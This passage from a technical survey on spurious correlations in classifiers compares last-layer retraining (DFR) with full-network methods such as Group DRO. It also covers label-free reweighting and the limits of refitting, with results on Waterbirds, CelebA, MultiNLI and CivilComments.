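To study reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. Their baseline was a ResNet-50 with its last layer fitted to 45,000 ordinary training images. They then refitted that layer on images with objects pasted onto random backgrounds, or on an equal mix of these and the originals.

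In one test, each test image was given seven new backgrounds: a background from another photograph, a painting and five plain colours. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases for the baseline, 92.4% after refitting on the pasted images and 93.1% after refitting on the mix. The baseline classified 14.8% of pasted images by their background instead of their object, compared with 11.2% after refitting on the pasted images and 11.7% after refitting on the mix. Refitting reduced the reliance on backgrounds, but about three quarters of the errors that matched the background remained. Accuracy on the original photographs fell only slightly with the mixed data, and a vision transformer gave similar results. The experiment did not include a network retrained in full on the same images, so it does not show how much more full retraining would have achieved.

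The texture experiment includes that comparison. When an image has the outline of one object and the surface texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify it by texture, while people tend to classify it by shape. Shape bias is the share of such images that a classifier assigns by shape. Training on Stylized ImageNet is one way to raise it. In this version of ImageNet, an algorithm repaints every image in the style of an artwork, so that texture no longer indicates the class.

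| What was trained (ResNet-50) | Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Whole network | stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Last layer only | stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Whole network | both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer only | both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |

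With stylised images alone, full training raised shape bias by 60.0 points, while refitting the last layer raised it by 12.6 and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 10.9 points. With stylised and ordinary images together, the gap in shape bias was much smaller, mainly because full training gained far less from the mixture. But on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the fully trained network was 5.0 points more accurate than the refitted one, which improved on the original network by less than one point.

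Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that shape bias depends largely on the last layer. They point to a network trained on both stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Its shape bias was only 20.5%, but it did well when transferred to outlining objects, which suggests that it had good features for shape. However, their own refit suggests that the features matter too. If the ordinary network's features had contained as much usable information about shape as those of the network trained on stylised images, a new last layer should have brought its shape bias much closer to 81.4%. They conclude that training from scratch is still better for getting the highest possible shape bias.

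### Comparisons on vision-language models

On newer models, DFR has done better than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, but retraining the network on specially made images has sometimes done better still. This evidence comes mainly from CLIP and SigLIP 2. Each has an image network and a text network, trained together to match pictures with captions. The image network, or encoder, then serves as a feature extractor for other tasks.

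In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that, with the encoder frozen, more elaborate ways of adapting the model did not consistently beat a new linear layer. Their correction infers the groups from the mistakes of a deliberately biased classifier, so it needs no group labels in the training data. They applied it to a CLIP ResNet-50 by training a linear layer, by learning the text prompts that stand for the groups (prompt tuning), and by training small extra networks that transform the features (adapters). Worst-group accuracy with the linear layer was 84.3% on Waterbirds, 91.1% on CelebA and 90.8% on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Prompt tuning gave 83.0%, 90.0% and 89.0%, and adapters gave 78.2%, 91.5% and 87.7%. The linear layer, with about 4,000 trainable parameters, was best on Waterbirds and MetaShift and 0.4 points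 behind adapters on CelebA. None of the three methods changes the encoder, so the experiment does not test full retraining.

Zhu and colleagues also tested DFR and Group DRO with the encoder frozen, so any gap between them comes from how each method fits a classifier to the same features. With the largest encoder, Group DRO beat DFR by 1.1 points on Waterbirds, 2.7 on CelebA and 1.6 on MetaShift. The choice of encoder again mattered more. On Waterbirds, DFR rose from 73.2% with the CLIP ResNet-50 to 89.7% with the largest encoder.

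*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compared DFR with two ways of retraining the whole encoder. The first fitted a linear layer and then applied ordinary fine-tuning. The second, the paper's own method, pasted cut-out objects onto many random backgrounds, trained the encoder to give an object nearly the same features on all of them, and then fitted an ordinary linear layer to the new features. The comparison used Waterbirds and a set of photographs in which the task is to tell men from women and the backgrounds are stereotyped, such as kitchens and construction sites. In both training sets, 95% of the images had the expected background.

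| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, CLIP | Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | Gender, CLIP | Gender, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.6% | 70.3% | 54.2% | 41.2% |
| DFR | 91.3% | 92.2% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Encoder retrained on random backgrounds | 92.1% | 93.2% | 75.7% | 75.8% |

DFR beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin, but only DFR had group labels, so the result is better evidence for balanced data than for freezing the encoder. Retraining the encoder on random backgrounds beat DFR by only about one point on Waterbirds, which is within the variation between runs. On the gender task, it beat DFR by 8.9 points with CLIP and 4.4 with SigLIP 2. Much of that lead came from the extra images rather than the special training objective, because training the encoder on the same pasted images with ordinary class labels reached 73.8% with CLIP and 76.2% with SigLIP 2.

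The method of Zaazou and Thomas needs no group labels, but it needs cut-out objects and works only if the spurious feature can be separated from the object in the image. They say it would not work on CelebA, where hair colour and gender belong to the same face. Its Waterbirds result also benefits from pasted images that come from the same collections of birds and backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds. Its clearest advantage is in data without any minority examples, where it still reached 91.8% with CLIP. Zaazou and Thomas left DFR out of that test because a balanced set could not be built without minority examples.

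Neither of these papers includes Group DRO applied to the whole encoder in its main comparisons, so they do not repeat the 2022 comparison on newer models. Refitting the last layer can also be improved without changing the encoder. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) rescaled the features and removed the correlations between them before fitting the last layer. DFR performed better on Waterbirds with these features than with raw or standardised ones. Whitening made no significant difference to DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI, so it is not an obvious way to close the gap to Group DRO on text.

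When examples from rare groups are very scarce, finding more data may matter more than choosing between DFR and Group DRO. Delzer and Bender took image classifiers that already relied on a spurious feature and corrected them either by refitting the last layer with DFR or by training all layers with Group DRO. Methods that use explanations of a classifier's decisions generally did better than both. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction. These new images can break the spurious correlation, whereas DFR and Group DRO can only give more influence to the few existing examples that do.

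## Where does the gain come from, and how much group information does it take?

DFR fits its last layer on examples with group labels, but refitting can also help without those labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) raised worst-group accuracy by refitting on a held-out part of the same imbalanced training data. They called this a "free lunch" but did not establish its cause. Later experiments traced most of the gain to the balance of the data used for the refit.

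### A "free lunch" from a held-out split

LaBonte and colleagues randomly split the training data into 95% and 5%. They trained the whole network by ERM on the larger part, then refitted the last layer on the smaller part. In both stages they balanced the classes by upsampling, drawing examples from rare classes more often. They compared this with class-balanced ERM on all the training data. Both procedures use the same examples and class labels, and neither involved tuning, so neither needs group labels, even for choosing settings.

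| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all the training data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 67.4% | 60.2% |
| ERM on 95%, last layer refitted on 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 64.4% | 80.7% |

Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on the four-group version of CivilComments and by 7.8 on CelebA. It fell by 3.0 points on MultiNLI, apparently because the first stage needed the missing data. The result for Waterbirds is unclear because the table shows no gain, but the same paper elsewhere reports 77.4% as the best of four splits.

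The gains are puzzling because a random split leaves both parts with the same mix of groups. On CelebA, the 5% part contains only about 70 blond men among about 8,100 images. A last layer fitted to this data should rely on gender about as much as the original did.

### Neural collapse and wide margins do not explain it

Hill and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, first suspected that the gain came from a combination of two known effects. One is neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class can shrink towards a single point, the class mean, late in training. Since 95% of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them, that point would mostly reflect waterbirds on water, and the last layer would learn to separate them from landbirds on land. Collapse occurs only on examples the network has trained on, so the features of held-out images would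 still be spread out.

The other effect concerns the refit. When gradient descent fits a linear layer to separable data without a penalty, the direction of the weights slowly approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues therefore expected a refit on uncollapsed features to end up close to a robust classifier, even on imbalanced data.

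They tested for collapse with

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ measures how far features scatter around their class mean, $\Sigma_B$ measures how far the class means lie from one another, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Full collapse gives a value of zero. On none of the four benchmarks did the value approach zero within the usual number of training steps, or even after more than three times as many. The values for training and held-out data also stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

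In this test, Hill and colleagues used 100,352 features per image for ResNet-50, 2048 at each of 49 image positions. But the last layer receives only the 2048 averages over those positions, which could behave differently.

The evidence against the margin explanation is stronger. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer had still not reached the max-margin direction. Theory predicts this slowness, since in the worst case the remaining error shrinks only like $\log\log t / \log t$ after $t$ steps. An effect that takes so long to appear cannot explain the gain from an ordinary refit. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

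### The balance of the held-out set does explain it

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class between 0.05 and 1, separately for the ERM data and the refit data. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM-only networks on the held-out examples.

Refitting clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and it lowered accuracy when that set had the lower one. Refitting at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network at that ratio. Across the ratios, the average correlation between the two accuracies was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. Each coefficient was computed from just five ratios, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. With the original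 group sizes and no balancing, refitting gave no clear gain over ERM on any of the four datasets.

Balancing the classes must therefore account for much of the free lunch, because it also partly balances the groups. How much it balances them depends on the dataset. The first two columns of the next table follow from the group sizes in the validation sets. The other columns give the worst-group accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues got in 2023 by refitting on half of each validation set.

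| | Smallest group's share | Its share with classes balanced | Refit, no balancing | Refit, classes balanced | Refit, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 20.9% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |

On CivilComments, class balancing nearly equalises the four groups and gives nearly the same result as full group balancing. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing. CelebA lies in between, because blond men still make up only 3% of the data after class balancing.

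Waterbirds is a special case because its validation set puts half of each kind of bird on each background, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Even without balancing, waterbirds on land make up 11.1% of this set, compared with 1.2% of the training set. This explains why Waterbirds was the only dataset on which an unbalanced refit beat ERM in 2023. When Hill and colleagues held out 20% of the training set instead, the advantage disappeared.

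LaBonte and colleagues also separated the effect of class balance from that of group balance. They began with 92 CelebA portraits from each group and replaced blond men with blond women, which kept the classes equal. With about two blond men left among the 368 portraits, worst-group accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 44.1% for ERM without class balancing. It rose to 78.2% with 23 blond men and 88.7% with all 92. Class balance alone brought a large gain, and increasing the number of blond men from about two to 23 added more than increasing it from 23 to 92.

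### Worst-group accuracy can collapse in long fine-tuning

The free-lunch gain also looked large because the ERM baseline was weak. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compared upsampling, loss reweighting and subsampling as ways to balance classes while fine-tuning whole networks. It used ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT for text, without early stopping, and trained about three times as long as usual on CelebA.

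On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both upsampling and reweighting, and ended no higher than without balancing. The suspected cause is overfitting to the minority group within the rarer class. On CelebA, class balancing makes each blond man count 5.7 times as much as each non-blond person, and a large network can memorise the 1,387 portraits of blond men. Class weights also lose their effect once a network fits its training data perfectly. Subsampling does not repeat any example more often than others, and worst-group accuracy did not collapse with it on either dataset.

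However, subsampling hurt performance on Waterbirds, where one of the small groups belongs to the larger class. To match the 1,113 waterbirds, it discards 70% of the landbirds and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues tried a mixture, discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one until the classes were balanced. This was the best method on Waterbirds (81.1%, with a 2:1 class ratio before upsampling) and on CivilComments (77.6%, with 3:1). On CelebA, plain subsampling was still best at 74.1%.

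Well-tuned early stopping appears to prevent most of the collapse, and Idrissi and colleagues got good results from upsampling after using group labels in an extensive search over settings. But using group labels for the balancing itself is not enough. When Hill and colleagues balanced groups instead of classes, both upsampling and reweighting still caused a collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, and reweighting also caused one on MultiNLI.

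The ERM baseline in the free-lunch experiment used upsampling, which works badly on the same two datasets where refitting helped most. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced refit generally brought a badly balanced network back to the level of the best class-balanced ERM. Three combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation, so group balance may not explain the whole gain.

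Refitting is still useful in practice because the best way to balance ERM differs between datasets, and a class-balanced refit makes that choice matter less. In the 2023 experiments, starting the refit from a network trained without class balancing lowered the score by at most 2.6 points on any of the four datasets.

### Why held-out data work better than reused data

The refit needs examples that the feature extractor has not trained on. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen tested this in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), at about the same time as Kirichenko and colleagues developed DFR. They trained a network by ERM on 70% of the training data and refitted the last layer on the other 30% with Group DRO. For comparison, they also refitted it on the data the network had trained on.

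| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.8% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Last layer refitted on reused data | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Last layer refitted on separate data | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Group DRO on the whole network | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |

Separate data made a difference of 10 to 21 points on three datasets. The one-point difference on CivilComments is within the variation between runs.

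Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by memorisation. A large network usually fits even its minority training examples, so their loss is close to zero and they provide almost no gradient to correct the last layer. Their features may also differ from those of new examples in the same groups. In a two-dimensional plot of Waterbirds features, the minority groups were more clearly separated from the majority groups in new images than in training images.

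Other experiments had similar results. DFR did worse on all four benchmarks when Kirichenko and colleagues reused training data to refit the last layer. When LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on the full training set with balanced classes, worst-group accuracy stayed within two points of class-balanced ERM on all four datasets.

Holding out data for the refit leaves less for training the feature extractor. Nguyen and colleagues found that mean accuracy was generally higher when more data went to the first stage, but the refit also needs enough minority examples. When 10% of the Waterbirds training set was held out, the refit had five or six waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy was 83.5%. With 30% held out, it was 89.6%.

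Equal group sizes are not always the best target, either. With the same features and the same 30% of the data, Nguyen and colleagues got 78.0% on MultiNLI by refitting with Group DRO, but 67.0% by reweighting the groups and 64.0% by subsampling them. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. They cite other work that found the best mix for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

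### Balancing groups without group labels

If better group balance is what helps, a method can try to infer which examples belong to minority groups. An ERM network tends to do badly on new examples from these groups, so its mistakes are a clue. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) uses this clue. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trained a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and refitted its last layer on the other 20%, with a weight for each example. (This is a different team from Qiu, Kuang and Goel.) The weight is

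$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}} .$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gave the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of refit examples in class $y$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR reduces to class-balanced reweighting. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ gets 42 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. The weights stay fixed during the refit, and a penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

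On Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although two of them together make up only 5% of the training data. AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 92.9% for DFR. Its worst-group accuracy was also close to DFR's on MultiNLI (73.4% against 74.7%) and on the 16-group version of CivilComments (68.7% against 70.1%). On a set of chest X-rays from two sources, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0% but lowered mean accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%.

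This approach has limits on CelebA, where AFR reached 82.0% and DFR reached 88.3%. The ERM network is least accurate on blond men, but it also does badly on blond women. There are more than sixteen times as many blond women, so they get most of the added weight. A small $\gamma$ gives blond men too little weight, while a large one gives blond women so much that accuracy on another group falls.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to find the best possible weights from the ERM predictions and class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. When they used the true group labels to set the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%. On CelebA, the method therefore lacks group information, and a better formula based on the same predictions is unlikely to make up for it.

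Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which LaBonte and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a few held-out examples instead of weighting all of them. It briefly trains the existing last layer on the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the highest scores, with balanced classes. One version scores each example by its loss. Another scores it by how much the network's predicted probabilities differ from those of a copy saved early in training, and a third by how much they differ when some features are switched off at random (dropout). The two versions based on disagreement need class labels only for the examples they pick.

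| How SELF chose the examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with an early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% | 79.1% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Highest loss | 92.6% | 83.0% | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% |

Choosing examples on which the model disagrees with an early copy of itself came within about three points of DFR on every dataset. But group balance does not explain these results well. On CivilComments, choosing by loss raised the share of toxic comments that mention an identity from 7% to 51%, yet it did far worse than choosing at random. After training on the chosen comments, the last layer still classified only 0.4% of them correctly. They were apparently so hard, or so badly labelled, that no last layer could fit them using the existing features.

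On CelebA, the examples chosen by disagreement with an early copy of the model included only about 2% blond men, compared with 1% in the held-out set. Choosing examples at random did almost as well, although its results varied widely between runs. Part of SELF's lead over the 73.7% from a class-balanced refit may therefore come from how it trains the last layer. SELF also used group labels to choose its settings, while the class-balanced refit used fixed settings.

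### How few group labels are enough?

A small number of group labels is enough to get most of the worst-group accuracy that the full set gives. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the group-labelled validation data and used what remained both to refit the last layer and to choose settings. With all of the data, worst-group accuracy was 90.9% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. With 5% of it (about 60 images for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA), worst-group accuracy was 87.8% and 87.3%.

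A few labels are more useful for tuning hyperparameters than for fitting the model. On Waterbirds, five labelled images were enough to tune AFR to nearly its best result, whereas DFR overfitted to the same five images and did worse than ERM. When labels were very scarce, AFR beat DFR on three of four datasets, but DFR overtook it on CelebA as labels became more plentiful.

Doing without group labels altogether is riskier because the best settings differ between datasets. Qiu and colleagues ran AFR for 100 steps with fixed values of $\gamma$ and no penalty:

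| Worst-group accuracy | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 4$ | $\gamma = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.3% | 76.2% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| CelebA | 75.9% | 81.1% | 72.1% | 61.0% |

Seven of the eight runs improved on ERM, which scored 72.6% and 47.2%, but the best value for one dataset was a poor choice for the other. Worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, can sometimes stand in for worst-group accuracy. In LaBonte and colleagues' 2024 experiments, choosing a balancing method by either measure gave the same result on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. All three datasets have classes of unequal size, so this may not hold for data like MultiNLI, which has equal classes but unequal groups.

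## When is retraining the last layer not enough?

Retraining the last layer is not enough when the final features hardly encode the core feature, when the new layer still uses the spurious feature, or when the fitting procedure favours the features that vary most. We cannot distinguish these problems by worst-group accuracy alone, and each has a different remedy.

### Noisy labels can weaken the core feature

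Networks learned almost nothing about the Dominoes photographs when the digit always matched the label. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) shows that ordinary training can also weaken the core feature when the correlation is imperfect. In the paper's analysis, the outcome depends on two kinds of noise. Core noise makes the label differ from what the core feature indicates, for example through labelling mistakes. Spurious noise makes the spurious feature differ from the label. Waterbirds has 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise.

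A simplified version of their model has a core signal $s$ and a spurious coordinate $u$. In the training data,

$$y = s + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad u = y + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}},$$

where the two noise terms are independent and have variances $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. In the refit and test data the correlation is gone, so $u = \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$. The predictor with the lowest squared error on the training data is a mixture:

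$$h = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

Suppose the feature extractor passes only this mixture to the last layer. A refit can then do no more than rescale it. Dividing by $\alpha$ restores the core signal to full strength, but it also magnifies the noise in the spurious coordinate:

$$\frac{h}{\alpha} = s + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{spu}}, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = \eta_{\text{core}}^2\left(1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right).$$

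No predictor can have an error below $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. If the core noise has a tenth of the variance of the spurious noise, the refit's error is within 10% of that minimum. If the core noise has ten times the variance, the error can be up to 11 times the minimum. Ye and colleagues prove the same factor as an upper bound for two-layer linear networks with many features, if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise and training runs for long enough. When the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound that also grows with the ratio.

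They tested the theory on real images by flipping labels. For each noise level, they fitted one last layer to the features of an ERM-trained network and another to the ImageNet features that network had started from. On Dominoes, ERM training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the core noise was lower than the spurious noise, but lowered it by as much as 12 points when the core noise was high. On Waterbirds, ERM training began to lower accuracy once they had flipped 6% of the labels, just above the 5% spurious noise.

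Their remedy, Freeze then Train, freezes some features so that training on the labels can't change them. It gets these features by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels, to the features of a pretrained network. It then trains the remaining features by ERM in a second copy of the network. In the main experiments, a quarter of the features were frozen.

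| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after the refit | 0% of labels flipped | 4% | 6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features trained by ERM | 95.0% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| A quarter frozen, the rest trained by ERM | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| All features frozen | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |

Ye and colleagues used only two groups, one for each background, because flipped labels make the usual four groups unreliable. This is partly why these accuracies are higher than those in earlier tables. The last row hardly changes because its features are chosen without labels. The remedy is well suited to Waterbirds because ImageNet features already distinguish the birds well. On CelebA, the average gain over ERM was only 0.3 points.

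### Drawing features from every layer

A network may also compute the core feature in an earlier layer and lose it on the way to the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore gave the new linear layer access to features from the whole network. They adapted Head2Toe, a method for transferring a trained network to a new task:

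1. Train the network by ERM, as in DFR.
2. Join the features of all layers into one long list and fit a linear layer to them on group-balanced data. A group-lasso penalty treats all the weights attached to one feature as a unit and pushes the units of unhelpful features towards zero.
3. Score each feature by the length of its weight vector and keep a fixed percentage with the highest scores.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the selected features on group-balanced data.

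They compared this with DFR and with a variant that kept the last layer's features but retrained the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers on balanced data.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | HAM10000 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 86.0% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Features from all layers | 88.6% | 90.9% | 69.7% |
| Normalisation layers retrained | 85.5% | 89.0% | 53.6% |

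The evidence that earlier layers help is modest. The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, but the resulting 88.6% is close to the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone. On Waterbirds, the extra features lowered accuracy by about two points.

The selected features also came mostly from the later layers, so those layers already held most of the useful information. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data instead, more of them came from early layers. They attribute this to strong spurious features in the early layers. If they are right, using the whole network also gives a classifier fit on unbalanced data more spurious features to rely on.

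### Reliance on coloured patches in skin images

Retraining the last layer can raise worst-group accuracy and still leave a classifier that relies on the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this reliance using the ISIC archive's images of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show coloured patches attached to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do.

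Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these images. They pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group. They then applied DFR using a validation set of 240 images, 60 per group.

| Accuracy | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

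The reported worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but this measures only the group that had the lowest accuracy under ERM. Benign lesions without a patch became the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy by the usual definition rose only to 77.7%.

The ERM network called about 35% of the malignant lesions benign, with or without a patch. These errors may be due more to the rarity of malignant images, which make up 12% of the training data, than to the patches. After the refit, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. A layer that used only the lesion probably would not show this pattern. One possible cause is that Le and colleagues built the missing group by adding artificial patches to malignant images, while every patch on a benign image was real. The new layer could have learned to tell the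 two kinds of patch apart, in which case balancing the groups introduced a new spurious feature.

Le and colleagues based their conclusion on the weights and on activation maps, which highlight the image regions that contribute to a prediction. DFR removed many features by setting 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. Yet in two of the three benign images they show, both the patch and the lesion still contributed to the refitted classifier's prediction.

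Individual features suggest why. Some responded only to patches, and DFR gave them zero weight. Others responded only to lesions. A third type responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the findings come from one dataset and that activation maps can be inaccurate. A handful of maps also cannot show how often a patch changes the diagnosis.

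### Testing reliance by swapping or removing a feature

A more direct test changes the spurious feature, leaves the core feature alone and measures how the output changes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with matched pairs of images from ImageNet-9. Both images in a pair show the same object at the same size and position, but one has a background from the object's own class and the other has a background from a randomly chosen class. Any difference in the output must then come from the background.

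The replacement background can itself affect the result, so *Inference Dynamics* repeats the comparison with the natural background removed. If the two comparisons agree, the result does not depend on which new background each object got. But removal can also affect the result. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the digit in Dominoes images with a black area, they noted that the network might classify the black area as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

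The opposite test keeps only the spurious feature. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained a network on ImageNet-9 objects with random backgrounds, then tested it on backgrounds without any objects. The network's accuracy was 15%, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine classes, so it had learned little from backgrounds.

When a feature is hard to edit out of an image, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, a test set can reverse its correlation with the label instead. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays where the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in 95% of cases. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. ERM reached 79% on test data without the correlation, but 46% when 95% of the cases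 had the reverse pairing. Sampling the rare combinations more often in training raised these to 88% and 84%. These experiments trained whole networks, so they do not show how well retraining only the last layer would work.

They do show that detecting a spurious feature in a network's features doesn't establish that its predictions depend on it. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the features used for diagnosis in 67% of cases. Penalizing statistical dependence between the features for diagnosis and those for sex reduced this to 54%, close to chance, but raised AUROC on the reversed test set only from 84% to 85%. On retinal scans where the spurious feature was an artificial image distortion, the same penalty reduced how often the distortion could be identified from 80% to 55% and raised AUROC from 90% to 98%, although results with rebalancing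 alone varied widely between runs.

### Average pooling mixes core and spurious information

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the reliance that remains after DFR and traced much of it to a step just before the last layer. They used Dominoes images with a digit as the spurious part and a CIFAR-10 photograph as the core part. For each image $x$, they replaced one part with the same part of another image and added up the absolute changes in the network's outputs $f$:

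$$E_{\text{core}} = \lVert f(x) - f(x \text{ with a new core part}) \rVert_1, \qquad E_{\text{spu}} = \lVert f(x) - f(x \text{ with a new spurious part}) \rVert_1 .$$

The core share is the average of $E_{\text{core}} / (E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}})$ over the images. If replacing the photograph changes the output by 3 and replacing the digit changes it by 1, the ratio for that image is 75%.

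| Method | Core share |
|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an additional layer before the last one | 83.0% |
| DFR with the last convolutional layer also retrained | 85.7% |
| Deep attention reweighting | 95.2% |
| ERM on data without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

DFR closed a little less than half of the gap between the first and last rows. Retraining more layers helped only slightly, so having too few trainable parameters does not seem to be the main obstacle.

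A convolutional network such as ResNet-18 produces feature maps, each of which records how strongly one feature responds at each position in the image. Average pooling then reduces each map to a single number. Chew and Wang found that the same map often responded to the digit at some positions and to the photograph at others. The map kept the two kinds of information separate, but averaging combined them. Giving this average a smaller weight in the last layer therefore reduces the digit's influence but also loses information about the photograph.

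Deep attention reweighting replaces the plain average over positions with a weighted one. A small attention module computes the weights separately for each image, so it can emphasise the positions that show the core feature even if they differ between images. The module and the last layer train together on the balanced data, while the rest of the network stays frozen.

This method improved on DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points on six image datasets. These accuracies are measured on all test images where the spurious correlation fails, so they are not comparable with the worst-group accuracies in earlier tables. The method did about as well as DFR on digits whose colour was the spurious feature, because colour and shape occupy the same positions and a different average cannot separate them.

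On Dominoes, the new method's core share was 13.6 points higher than DFR's, but its accuracy was only 3.4 points higher (79.0% against 75.6%). A digit can affect a network's output without changing its prediction, so accuracy alone does not measure all of the remaining reliance on the digit.

### The fit favours directions with high variance

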